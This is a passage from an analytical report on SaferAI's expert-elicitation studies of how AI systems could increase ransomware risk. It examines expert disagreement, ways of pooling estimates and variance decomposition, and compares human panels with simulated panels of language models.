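Differences build up like this only if the same expert gives the higher answer on every factor. Suppose the two experts swap their answers on attempts and damage, so that one gives 3, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.2 and the other gives 1.2, 3, 1.2 and 2. The gap on each factor is as large as before, but the totals are now 6.5-fold and 8.6-fold. Experts can therefore disagree more about individual factors without disagreeing more about total risk. Checking whether this happened would require a separate total for each of the nine experts, but the published totals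 pool them.

Disagreements about probabilities also multiply. The baselines of the six steps multiply to about 3.3%, so if every step became certain, the chance of completing all six would rise about 30-fold. The full scenario has four more steps, which start at 85% or 90% and which the experts did not estimate. Including them lowers the baseline to about 1.9%, but making the six steps certain would still raise it about 30-fold. A 30-fold rise is an extreme case because it requires every victim to pay, and the experts pointed out that some companies refuse as a matter of policy. Without the payment step, the other five multiply to 11%, so the chance of completing them could rise at most about ninefold.

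The table shows how far apart two experts can end up without disagreeing much about any step.

| Step | Baseline | Cautious expert | Less cautious expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Execution | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| Impact | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Financial theft | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| All six steps | 3.3% | 6.6% | 28% |

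The two experts differ by at most 25 percentage points on any step, but one thinks a complete attack is more than four times as likely as the other does. Disagreement that looks modest and steady at each step may therefore be large for the attack as a whole.

Murray and colleagues also measured how much each of the four main factors contributed to the uncertainty in total risk across their nine scenarios, and found that no single factor dominated. Eight of the scenarios use only simulated experts, so this is limited evidence about human experts, but it does suggest that the probability of success matters to total risk despite its ceiling.

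### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

The simulated totals in the larger study vary partly because each expert is unsure and partly because the experts differ from one another.

The *law of total variance* separates the two. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. If every expert has the same weight:

Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

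The first term measures each expert's uncertainty, and the second measures disagreement between experts. Suppose two experts expect success rates of 30% and 60%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. Their individual variances average 4. Each mean is 15 points from the midpoint, so the variance between them is 225. The total variance is 229, which gives a standard deviation of about 15 points. Suppose instead that two experts both expect 45%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their individual variances average 225 and the variance between them is zero, so the total standard deviation is again 15 points.

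Both pairs have the same total spread, but it comes almost entirely from disagreement in the first pair and entirely from uncertainty in the second. If the second pair were less sure about a stronger system, with standard deviations of 25 points, the total spread would be two thirds wider even though they still agreed completely.

The published results differ in which of the two they contain.

| Published result | Uncertainty | Disagreement |
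|---|---|---|
| Workshop estimates for each puzzle | No | Yes |
| Variance across experts for each risk factor | No | Yes |
| Width of an expert's plausible range | Yes | No |
| Error bars on the uplift in total risk | Yes | Yes |
| Distributions of total annual damage | Yes | Yes |

Murray and colleagues found that the distributions of annual damage became wider and flatter as AI capability increased in almost all of the nine scenarios. These distributions combine each expert's uncertainty with disagreement between experts, so the widening can't show that the experts disagreed more. The distributions are also in dollars, so they widen when AI multiplies all damage by the same factor. If baseline damage could be anywhere from $100 million to $400 million and AI triples it, the range becomes $300 million to $1.2 billion. That range is three times as wide in dollars, but the top is still four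 times the bottom.

Their comparison of tails avoids the problem with dollars. But it rescales every distribution so that the middle half is equally wide, so it can't show whether the middle half has widened.

Another difficulty is that the experts gave their most likely value, which is not the average if their range is lopsided. For quantities, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve called a PERT distribution, whose average is:

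Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The lowest and highest values here are the limits of the fitted curve, which can lie outside the range the expert stated. Suppose two experts both think 300 attempts a year is most likely. The first expert's curve runs from 200 to 400, so its average is 300. The second's runs from 200 to 2,000, so its average is about 570. Their best guesses are identical, but the law of total variance measures disagreement between experts using the averages, so it gives a large disagreement.

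The quantities being estimated can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so an expert who is less sure about a stronger system will often extend their range upwards. This raises the expert's average even if their best guess stays the same. If some experts extend their ranges and others don't, their averages will differ more as uncertainty grows.

### Combining the estimates

Both studies followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method that does not require experts to agree. The researchers must therefore combine the experts' answers mathematically, which is called *pooling*.

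Large values have a lot of influence on the ordinary mean. The median is the middle value, so it doesn't depend on how far away the others are. The geometric mean is found by multiplying the estimates together and taking the root (the fifth root for five experts), which is the same as averaging their logs and converting back. A doubling and a halving therefore cancel out. The table compares these methods on two made-up panels, whose members estimate the factor by which AI will multiply a risk.

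| Method | Panel that nearly agrees: 1, 1.05, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | Divided panel: 1.2, 1.5, 2, 10, 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.13 | 10.9 |
| Geometric mean | 1.12 | 4.3 |
| Median | 1.1 | 2 |

How the estimates are combined hardly matters for the first panel, but the second panel's estimates show a doubling by the median and an elevenfold rise by the mean. If the two sets of estimates were one panel's answers about a weak system and a strong one, the mean would rise almost tenfold between them and the median would less than double. One or two experts can therefore produce a steep curve of risk against capability. Without the expert who said 40, the second panel's mean drops from 10.9 to 3.7, its geometric mean from 4.3 to 2.4 and its median from 2 to 1.75.

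The simulation in the larger study produces a *mixture*, which keeps the whole range of opinion instead of reducing it to one number. If the five numbers in the divided panel are the experts' averages, the mixture also has an average of 10.9, but it still shows that two of the five experts expect at least a tenfold rise.

*Performance weighting* gives more influence to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. If the expert who said 40 did badly and received 5% of the weight, with the rest divided equally among the others, the panel's mean would be 5.5. If that expert did very well and received half the weight, the mean would be 22. The first panel's mean would stay between 1 and 1.3 under any weights. Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight. Performance weighting would have required suitable test questions, which are hard to write without data linking test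 scores to real attacks.

The order in which researchers pool and multiply the estimates also matters. For the two experts whose totals were 27-fold and about 2-fold, the arithmetic mean of the totals is 14.5. Averaging their answers for each factor first and then multiplying gives 9.5, because this loses the fact that the same expert was higher on every factor. The geometric mean is 7.5 either way. The simulation keeps each expert's answers together by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time.

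If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct estimate of expected damage, no matter how much one person's answer affects it. If extreme answers are more likely to be mistakes, the median or geometric mean is safer. A panel's answers alone aren't enough to determine which is true.

Pooling also affects claims about thresholds. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues hope that risk models will support claims such as 90% confidence that annual damage will exceed $1 billion once an AI model passes a certain score. If one of nine experts is certain that damage will exceed $1 billion and the other eight are certain that it won't, an equally weighted mixture of their estimates gives an 11% chance. Adding a tenth expert who agrees with the majority would lower that to 10%, even if the threat hadn't changed.

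Probabilities depend less on how the estimates are combined. For the workshop's hardest puzzle, the mean is 58%, the geometric mean 56% and the median 70%. The median is higher because Group A had three members left and Group B had two. If one more member of Group A had dropped out, the median would have been about 54%.

### The workshop's fitted curve

The workshop's curve comes from a Bayesian method that gives less weight, possibly much less, to the puzzles that divided the experts. A common rule weights each average by the inverse of its variance. The variance was more than a hundred times greater on the hardest puzzle than on the easiest, so under that rule the easiest would count more than a hundred times as much as the hardest. The workshop's method need not follow the rule exactly.

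This weighting makes sense when disagreement is random error around one true value. But on the hardest puzzle, the experts were split between two lines of argument. The close agreement on the easiest puzzle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers had told everyone to start from 25%, and an expert who sees little effect will naturally stay near that figure. The puzzles that gave the experts the least to disagree about therefore constrain the curve most.

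The band around such a curve shows uncertainty about the average, not the spread of opinion. If 50 experts split in the same proportions as the five on the hardest puzzle, the band around their average would run from roughly 53% to 63%. It would be narrow because the panel is large, even though every expert's estimate would fall outside it.

### Order, wording and panel size

Some workshop experts felt pulled to raise their estimates because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, and this pull alone could produce much of the widening. Suppose one expert adds 10 points for every new puzzle and another adds 3, whatever the puzzles contain. After five puzzles the gap between them is 35 points, close to the 37 in the workshop. Random error can also accumulate. If each expert starts from their last answer and adds a new random error with a standard deviation of 5 points each time, the errors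 after five puzzles have a standard deviation of about 11.

However, between the second and third puzzles, two of the five experts lowered their estimates and one kept the same figure, so the experts were not simply giving a higher number each time. The order of the puzzles may have exaggerated the widening, but the experts were also responding to the puzzles themselves.

Those lower estimates raise a different problem, because a system that can solve a harder puzzle and everything easier should be at least as useful to an attacker as one that stops at the easier puzzle. Expert A1, who cut their estimate from 45% to 40%, seems to have judged how useful *Unbreakable* was in itself instead of treating it as a marker of general ability. The larger study's instructions ruled out that reading, so estimates there should logically rise steadily, and only the size of the steps could result from the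 order.

The same ambiguity in a question can produce a larger gap between estimates at higher capability. Suppose two experts agree that a system that always solves an easy puzzle would add 4 points to the criminals' chances, and that one that always solves a hard puzzle would add 40. One expert takes "can solve" to mean every time. The other takes it to mean one time in four, and so expects a quarter of the gain. Their estimates differ by 3 points on the easy puzzle and 30 on the hard one, although they have the same opinion of AI. The workshop's question didn't specify how often a system had to succeed, so some of the gap between Groups A and B could have arisen this way.

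Excluding the two people who had misread the question was right, but it may have made the widening look steeper. Murray and colleagues note that differences in interpretation especially affected the early puzzles, so if those two gave unusual answers, removing them narrowed the range mainly for the easier puzzles.

The panel is so small that one answer can reverse the trend. If B6's initial estimate of 75% is included, disagreement before discussion fell as capability rose, from a range of 50 percentage points on the easiest puzzle to 38 on the hardest. B6 did not answer the hardest puzzle.

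The larger study, with nine experts, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If experts' estimates follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among all such experts could plausibly be 0.7 to 1.9 times the figure measured in a random sample of nine, or 0.6 to 2.9 times the figure from a sample of five. If two separate panels of nine had each estimated a different capability level, a doubling of the standard deviation between them could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the same nine people answered at every level, and an expert who tends to give high estimates does so throughout. But they were not a random sample, so these ranges are probably too narrow.

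The choice of scale also affects which outlying answers have the most influence. One expert in the larger study gave an answer three times lower than the baseline. If the factor had been attempts per year, with a baseline of 200, that answer would have been about 67. In raw numbers, it is 133 below the baseline, while an estimate of triple the baseline is 400 above it. On a log scale, the two are equally far from the baseline. Using logs therefore reduces the influence of very high estimates but increases the influence of a mistaken low one.

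### How to tell an artefact from a difference of opinion

SaferAI has most of the data needed for a proper test. An analyst could express each estimate as a change from its baseline, using log odds for probabilities and logs for quantities. Neither scale has a ceiling, so changes in probabilities and quantities would be easier to compare. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so the analyst would have to cap such answers at, say, 99% and check whether a different cap changed the result.

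The analyst would then calculate uncertainty and disagreement for each factor at each capability level, and compare disagreement with the experts' average expected uplift. If disagreement stayed constant on these scales, the reported widening would be a result of the units used. If it grew in proportion to expected uplift, that would suggest a stable difference over how much weight to give test results, like the one between the workshop's two groups. If it grew faster than expected uplift, the experts would be disagreeing about stronger systems in a way they did not about weaker ones.

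The analyst should repeat all of this nine times, leaving out a different expert each time, and once more without the answers that look like mistakes. Calculating a separate total for each expert would show whether the experts' differences add up across factors or cancel out.

Testing whether task order and wording affect the widening requires new estimates. Researchers could shuffle the tasks, and could tell half of the experts that "can solve" means every time and the other half that it means occasionally. They could also ask about an attack step with a baseline of 5%, which leaves room for a twentyfold rise. If disagreement grew for that step but not for one that starts at 80%, the 100% ceiling would probably explain why the larger study found no widening for probabilities.

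## Why might experts disagree more about stronger systems?

Experts on both SaferAI panels expected weak AI systems to give attackers little help. In the malware workshop, all five people who gave complete, usable answers thought that a system able to solve only the easiest puzzle would raise the criminals' chance of success by 3 percentage points or less. In the larger study, the nine experts generally agreed that a system able to do only the easier tasks would hardly help a criminal group break into a network.

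The experts had several reasons for disagreeing about stronger systems, but not all of them would make disagreement grow with capability. An expert who believes that a lack of money and criminal contacts holds attackers back more than a lack of skill can agree with everyone else about weak systems and still expect far less from strong ones. But an expert who doubts that coding skill helps in a ransom negotiation may have the same doubt about every system, which would keep the experts equally far apart at every capability level.

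### The arguments, factor by factor

The nine experts discussed all ten risk factors in their online workshop. Murray and colleagues summarised the arguments without recording how many people made each one, so some of those below may come from a single expert. The arguments all concern attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees.

| Risk factor | Why a strong system might help a lot | Why it might help little |
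|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | New groups could start up with old ransomware code that is free to copy | Joining an established operation takes money, and newcomers have no reputation |
| Attempts per group per year | AI could automate the slowest work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits | More attacks attract more attention, so groups may not want to make them |
| Initial access | The harder tasks exploit flaws of the kind that let attackers in | Some of the hardest tasks have less to do with web applications |
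| Execution | Weaker groups would gain, and the strongest systems could help every group | An established group already has the skill |
| Privilege escalation | Small firms often configure their systems badly, and faster work lowers the risk of detection | Success depends on the victim's set-up, unless AI can find flaws that nobody knows about |
| Lateral movement | AI could automate hours of human trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms, and outdoing skilled humans is hard |
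| Impact | A system that can reason at length would rarely fail | Backups or strong monitoring could still stop it |
| Financial theft | AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasive threats | Company policy often decides whether a victim pays |
| Ransom per attack | Groups could make crueller threats, for example to harm hospital patients | Groups already set demands by what a firm can afford, and a larger one might close it |
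| Recovery cost per attack | Attackers who get further into a network do more damage | In a small firm, administrator rights already open most systems |

The two sides gave similar estimates for impact (encrypting the victim's data). Those estimates stayed flat for the easier tasks and then rose sharply. The only obstacles anyone named for a very strong system were good backups and monitoring, which most small firms lack.

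Several of the objections concern the victim. A firm that refuses on principle to pay ransoms won't pay however capable the attacker's AI is, and a firm with a turnover of $10 million can't pay $50 million. An expert who thinks such limits matter most will expect uplift to level off as AI improves, while other experts' estimates keep rising.

### From contest puzzles to real networks

The inference gap consists of differences like those between a contest puzzle and a real intrusion. A contest puzzle contains one problem, and the solver knows it has a solution. *Frog WAF*, the hardest puzzle in the malware workshop, runs in a closed environment without internet access, and the solver wins by reading a hidden file. Real intruders have to find a weakness themselves, deal with many interdependent systems, and avoid being noticed.

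If a sceptic discounts every puzzle result by the same proportion, as Group B roughly did, the gap between the gains they expect and the gains other experts expect will grow in percentage points as the puzzles get harder, but the ratio between those gains will stay the same.

However, a harder puzzle may also look more like real work, which would leave experts less to infer. Expert A1's workshop comments suggest this. A1 called the second puzzle, *Network Tools*, a "toy" example and thought that a system able to solve it still wouldn't help malware evade security software. A1 found the fourth puzzle more realistic than the earlier ones, and noted that the fifth required working across several environments in different programming languages. A3 could imagine a Fortune 500 company using an application like the one in the fifth puzzle.

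If Group A increasingly trusted the puzzles while Group B stayed sceptical, Group B's expected gain should have shrunk as a share of Group A's. That share didn't fall steadily, so the estimates don't support this stronger version of the argument, but five experts are too few to rule it out.

Researchers could test which group is right by running a range of AI systems on both contest puzzles and complete practice networks with active defenders. The results would favor Group A's reading if the systems that solve harder puzzles also get much further through the networks, and Group B's if all the systems get stuck at the same early stage. Murray and colleagues argue that building more contest puzzles won't help, because the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter. They recommend using tests that are closer to real attacks and combining tests that have unrelated weaknesses.

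### What holds attackers back

*Affiliates* carry out many ransomware attacks, breaking into companies with an operator's software and sharing the ransom with the operator. In the larger study's workshop, some experts argued that the hardest part of becoming an affiliate is not technical. LockBit, a well-known operator, asked would-be affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. An AI system that finds software flaws does not provide that deposit or give LockBit a reason to trust the applicant.

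Other experts replied that newcomers could do without an operator by reusing old ransomware code, especially in countries where the rule of law is weak. The objection was that victims take a ransom demand more seriously when it comes from a group with a known name and a blog that people visit. Some also suggested that the number of groups could grow without any newcomers. The experts were told to assume a wider pool of about 200 actors at this level, and more of them might target small firms or use *double extortion*, in which attackers steal data as well as encrypting it.

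A non-technical limit like this would make experts' estimates diverge at higher capability. Suppose two experts agree that, as AI improves through four levels, the number of groups with enough technical skill will be 11, 15, 30 and 80. One thinks skill is all the groups need and gives those numbers. The other thinks only 15 groups could find the money and contacts, and answers 11, 15, 15 and 15. Their estimates match for the two weaker systems, but for the strongest one the first expert's estimate is more than five times the second's. The ratio between their estimates grows along with the difference, whereas a constant discount for the inference gap would widen only the difference.

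The same reasoning applies to attempts per year. The experts described finding flaws and writing exploits as the most time-consuming part of an attack, so a system that does both could free a group to attack many more firms. Sceptics asked whether groups would want to, given the risk of attracting attention. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that attackers do some things slowly on purpose to avoid looking suspicious (Lohn, 2025). A faster system is of little use for those activities.

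But a lack of skill does keep some people out. In ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026), Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University recalls that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker. Skill could be the limit for some people and criminal contacts the limit for others. In that case, a well-connected criminal who can't program would gain a lot from AI, while a skilled programmer with no criminal contacts would gain little. The overall effect would depend on how many people there are of each kind, and the panel had no data on that.

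Past leaks of ransomware code could provide some evidence. When an operator's code becomes public, newcomers need less skill but still need money and a reputation, so a jump in the number of active groups after a leak would suggest that skill had been the main limit. Records that police seize from operators might also show how many people apply to become affiliates and why operators turn them away.

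### Averaging over different attackers and routes

Even attackers in the same tier differ in skill. In the discussion of execution (running malicious code), some experts argued that AI could help the weaker OC3 groups and so raise the average without helping the strongest ones. Others replied that the weaker groups may matter little. The top eight brokers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of all listings, and attacks are probably similarly concentrated among a few affiliates. Operators also give better-defended targets to more skilled affiliates.

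Suppose weaker groups make up 80% of groups but carry out only 20% of attacks, and a moderately strong system raises the weaker groups' chance of success by 20 percentage points and nobody else's. The average gain is 16 points per group but only 4 points per attack. Two experts who agree on these facts could therefore give very different estimates if one pictures a typical group and the other a typical attack. The risk model multiplies the probability of success by the total number of attempts, so the average per attack is the right input.

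Both averages are zero when a system is too weak to help either kind of group, and both are 20 when it is strong enough to add 20 points for everyone. This explanation therefore predicts that disagreement peaks in the middle of the capability scale. It can't account for disagreement that keeps growing up to the hardest task, unless the strongest groups still gain nothing at that level.

Lateral movement (spreading through the network) raises a similar problem because attackers can do it in several ways, such as exploiting a technical flaw or tricking an employee. Some experts thought that AI could help with trickery without being very capable, but that only strong AI could help with technical flaws. An expert thinking mainly of trickery would therefore expect uplift earlier on the scale than one thinking mainly of technical flaws. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves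 experts to combine all the ways AI could help with a step in their heads, which may have made the estimates worse.

Researchers could remove much of this disagreement by asking experts separately about weak groups, strong groups and each route, then combining the answers with an agreed set of weights. Any remaining disagreement would be about the effect of AI itself or about the weights.

### Does a good coder make a good negotiator?

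Some of the nine experts said it was hard to link hacking puzzles to ransom payments because of how developers train AI systems. Earlier systems got most of their abilities from *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. This improved many abilities together, so a system that coded well usually wrote and argued well too. Developers now rely more on *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and these experts thought it could produce systems that are excellent at science and programming but not much better at writing. If so, a high score on hacking puzzles is weaker evidence of negotiating ability than it used to be.

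Other arguments did not depend on training. A system that is good at hacking might find more valuable data to threaten a company with, which would help attackers even if the system negotiated badly. AI could also help with persuasion, particularly in countries where English is not the main language. Some experts argued, however, that the police have professional negotiators who are far better than any AI.

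An expert who thinks puzzle scores are no guide to negotiating skill must rely on a general impression of how persuasive AI is. If one such expert puts the chance of payment at 35% for every system and another puts it at 50%, they will be 15 points apart at every level. If a third expert thinks that hacking and negotiating skill improve together, their estimates will rise with the difficulty of the puzzles and move away from the first expert's. Doubt about the link can therefore produce a constant difference, or a growing one if someone on the panel believes in the link. In the larger study, disagreement about probabilities did not generally widen, which fits a constant difference better.

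Disagreement about the size of ransoms can grow more, because experts may have different kinds of victim in mind. An expert who imagines an accountancy firm will expect the firm's bank balance to limit the ransom, while one who imagines a clinic, where attackers could threaten to harm patients, may think that a ruthless group with a strong AI system could demand much more.

A direct test would have AI systems negotiate simulated ransoms with professional negotiators, and compare the results with the systems' scores on Cybench's hacking tasks. If the results and scores were only weakly related, Cybench would be the wrong test for these factors, and better estimates would need a test of persuasion. Murray and colleagues list the lack of such tests for social engineering (tricking people) as a limitation of their models.

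### How defenders respond

The larger study left out new defences, so experts' differing views about them should not have affected the estimates much. Those differences would affect any forecast of actual damage based on the estimates.

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each one. Attackers need only one success, for example, and they choose whom to strike and when. But they must get through every layer of defence, in a network that the defender designed and can watch. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer about which side AI will favour.

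His account also gives a reason to expect more disagreement about stronger systems. He describes 2025 AI as an unreliable assistant that speeds up both attackers and defenders. It helps experts find flaws, which defenders can fix and attackers can exploit. AI at the level of a human expert would have larger effects in both directions. Small organisations could have skilled defenders whom they can't afford today, while many more attackers would have skills that only the best groups have now.

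Lohn also considers AI that is better than any human expert and constrained only by hard limits, such as mathematical ones. Even that system could not directly break software that has been proved secure, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. It might break much of today's encryption, which experts believe is hard to crack but have not proved secure. The damage would then depend on how much of their software and encryption defenders had replaced by then. Lohn describes these assessments as preliminary.

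When AI helps both attackers and defenders more, the net effect is harder to predict. Suppose a weak system would let attackers do 10% more damage, and experts estimate that defenders using it would prevent 5% to 10% of the total. Damage would then be between 1% lower and about 5% higher than before. Now suppose a strong system would let attackers do five times as much damage, and experts estimate that defenders would prevent 50% to 90% of it. Damage could then fall by half or rise to two and a half times its original level, even though the experts agree about how much attackers gain.

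This disagreement need not widen if defenders always adopt the same tools as quickly as attackers and benefit equally, because the two effects would then roughly cancel at every level. Most of the argument is about who adopts AI first. Two of the attackers' advantages on Lohn's list affect this, because defenders need their systems to be reliable and have to get through more bureaucracy before they can change anything.

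*AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* (Galvin, 2026) announces a 2026 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The National Academies conclude that risk will be higher in the near term but that, with investment and coordination, security will be stronger in the long run. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, warns that more advanced AI could give attackers a decisive advantage if the government doesn't intervene. These forecasts are compatible, because the long-run improvement depends on institutions acting and the warning describes what could happen if they don't. Two experts asked only how much damage a strong system would cause might make opposite assumptions about this without realising it.

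When AI finds a flaw in widely used software, researchers could record how long companies take to fix it and how long attackers take to exploit it. If companies' lead over attackers grew as AI improved, that would support the more hopeful forecasts. To keep different assumptions about defences from adding to the disagreement, researchers could also ask experts for two estimates, one with today's defences and one with defences that make full use of AI.

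### Beyond the systems anyone has seen

None of the experts had seen an AI system that could do the hardest tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the experts' estimates of quantities vary more for stronger systems partly because of real uncertainty about what success on advanced tasks would mean for actual attacks.

Small differences in how experts extrapolate can compound. Suppose two experts agree about the strongest system they have seen, but one thinks that each further level of capability will multiply the number of attacks by 1.2 and the other thinks 1.5. The second expert's estimate is 1.25 times the first's after one level and about 2.4 times after four. If experts extrapolate this way, the gap between their estimates should widen on a log scale as well as in raw numbers, and each expert's own range should also widen.

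But a lack of experience doesn't always produce disagreement. The experts had just as little experience when they estimated probabilities, yet those estimates did not generally spread out. Some experts reasoned that such a strong system would almost always succeed at certain steps. Experts can agree about a system they have never seen if they expect it to reach the same limit, but quantities like the number of attacks have no obvious limit to agree on.

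Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same experts the same questions again after AI has improved. If the disagreement came from extrapolating, it should shrink for the capability levels AI has reached by then and remain for those still ahead. If it came from the inference gap, seeing a system solve the hard puzzles would do little to reduce it, because the experts would still disagree about how well the system would do in a real network.

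## Do language models playing experts disagree in the same way?

Asking a human panel the same questions after every advance in AI would be slow. In the larger SaferAI study, the process that the nine experts followed takes weeks or months for one scenario, and the study needed thousands of estimates across nine scenarios. The human experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used *simulated experts*, which are language models prompted to answer as a described kind of expert. They also ran simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with the humans'.

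The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts, and often about different things. Their estimates of some quantities spread further apart for stronger AI systems. But the size of that spread doesn't reliably show how wrong the estimates might be, because all five simulated experts used the same underlying model.

### Five descriptions of one model

The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers gave it five descriptions, or *personas*. Each description includes a professional background and a "bias".

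| Persona | Background | Bias written into the description |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | Ten years of monitoring networks for attacks | Conservative about what attackers can do |
| Malware reverse engineer | Antivirus research laboratory | Stresses how hard malware is to build |
| AI security researcher | PhD in computer science | Understands what language models can and can't do |
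| Threat intelligence analyst | Former intelligence work | Reasons from how real attackers behave |
| Security compliance officer | Certified in security management | Averse to risk; stresses how well defences work |

The paper labels the last persona "Security Software Developer" but describes a compliance officer. None of the five personas specialises in ransom negotiation, which matters for two of the ten risk factors.

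The prompt contained a persona and the baseline for one risk factor. The model first broke a test task into the steps needed to solve it and judged how hard they were. It then reasoned about what a system with that ability could do, gave a first estimate, considered what its range of plausible values would imply, and gave a final estimate. The model did only one round because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. One human cybersecurity expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

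### Close on probabilities, low on quantities

On probability factors, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the baseline for encrypting a victim's data is 80%, and a panel that ignored AI and repeated that baseline would be at most 20% below any expert who thought AI helped.

The human and simulated experts' written reasons differed in ways that the averages don't reflect. Some human experts put the chance of successful encryption near 100% for the harder tasks, while the simulated experts repeatedly cited offline backups and other defences that AI could not overcome. The probability that victims would pay was among those the human experts disagreed about most, but the simulated experts agreed, at every capability level, that AI would hardly affect it.

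For quantity factors, the simulated estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. The human panel also expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones. Gaps on individual factors can easily multiply to that size. If the simulated estimates were half the human ones for the number of groups, attempts per group and damage per attack, and 6% lower for each of the six probabilities, the simulated total would be about a twelfth of the human total.

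The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, even though they were told in the prompt that the AI system could do both. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack step, or that it may have judged difficulty more accurately than they had in their ranking.

### Does their disagreement widen with capability?

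Several findings about the simulated panel seem to conflict. According to a summary of its reasoning, disagreement "widens substantially" as capability increases, and the variance of total damage grows in almost all of the nine scenarios. Yet the simulated panel's estimates were closer together than the human panel's, and its tails showed no clear pattern.

The phrase "widens substantially" summarises written arguments, not a statistic, and applies only to disagreement about the number of criminal groups and the number of attempts per group in the ransomware scenario. For weak systems, the simulated experts agreed that few new groups would appear. For the hardest task, some expected a modest increase, from groups that had narrowly lacked the skill, while others expected a complete change in who could attack.

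Other factors followed different patterns. On privilege escalation, the simulated experts agreed about the weakest and strongest systems but split over the fourth of the five tasks that the humans also saw. That task involves exploiting how a web server handles requests, and they disagreed about whether that skill would carry over to taking control of a computer. On lateral movement, where human estimates varied widely, nearly all the simulated experts thought the layout of the victim's network mattered more than the attacker's skill.

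The growing variance of total damage is weak evidence of disagreement, because it is measured in dollars and mixes disagreement with each expert's own uncertainty. The comparison with humans concerns the size of the spread, not how it changes with capability. Suppose simulated experts expect 11 to 13 groups with a weak system and 20 to 30 with a strong one, while humans expect 10 to 30 and 20 to 200. The simulated range grows fivefold but is narrower than the human range at both levels.

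The human panel's tails became heavier at each successive capability level, while the simulated panel's were similar at all three levels and lightest for the state of the art. This comparison rescales every distribution, so it can't show whether the estimates spread out.

### Testing simulated panels against known answers

*Scalable Delphi*, which Lorenz and Fritz first released in February 2026, tests simulated panels more directly. They adapted SaferAI's five personas and restored the second round. Each simulated expert gives an estimate with reasons, a mediator model summarises the answers without attributing them, and the experts then revise. The panel's estimate is the average of the final answers. Running the ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

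Nobody knows the true uplift, so the researchers began with a question with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking test and asked the panel to estimate it from other scores and a description of the agent. They did this for BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, which is built on 1,507 software vulnerabilities. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. On BountyBench, using the average score for each type of task as the estimate gave a correlation of 0.79.

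The panels used the evidence they were given rather than just recalling published scores. When the researchers asked for Cybench scores from memory, the average errors were 18.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. With the other evidence, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9. Hiding the names of the agents and the test reduced the correlation on Cybench to around zero or below, so the estimates depended on relevant information.

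These are good results for predicting test scores, but SaferAI's experts were given the test performance and had to estimate what it meant for real attacks. A panel could predict every score and still be badly wrong about how many firms a criminal group would attack.

### Which humans do the simulated panels resemble?

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated Murray and colleagues' malware workshop with language models playing the experts. In the original workshop, the two human discussion groups differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's average differed from Group A's by only 5 points. Lorenz and Fritz point out that this is closer than the two human groups were to each other, but it also puts the panel at least 11.6 points from the more sceptical Group B. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were generally higher than Group A's. Anyone using either panel's average instead of the workshop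 would have missed Group B's more sceptical view.

A later revision of the paper added SaferAI's ransomware study. Both simulated panels stayed close to the human medians on probabilities, but they differed greatly on the two count estimates. The table gives each panel's median after the second round, for a system that can do the hardest task.

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
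| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the two medians gives a rough total of 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, almost 19 times as many, compared with 12,000 for the human experts. SaferAI's simulated experts had tended to be more conservative than humans, but Opus 4.1's total is far above the human figure, so simulated experts don't always give lower estimates.

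The written reasons do not explain this gap. Every second-round answer to these questions, from both panels, mentioned limits that AI can't remove, such as law enforcement. The panels mentioned the same limits but gave very different estimates. This is also a reason for caution about the SaferAI summaries, because arguments can sound more or less divided than the estimates they accompany.

The revision also covers a study by Bamber and colleagues (2019) of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. There, too, the simulated panels' ranges, like the human panel's, widened for later years and greater warming. In the high-warming case for 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

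### A mistake that four out of five shared

The simulated panels agreed on the size of ransoms, but for a bad reason. The experts' worksheet listed an average payment of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%, but didn't make clear whether to start from $550,000, the average among victims who pay, or $165,000, the average across all victims. The humans used $550,000, while four of the five simulated experts in each panel used $165,000.

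In the Opus 4.1 panel, discussion made this worse. The one simulated expert who had started from $550,000 first estimated $575,000 for the easiest task. After the mediator's summary showed that the other estimates were much lower, it cut this to $275,000, saying its estimate was an outlier. This brought the panel's estimates closer together, but it removed the only one that used the same starting point as the humans.

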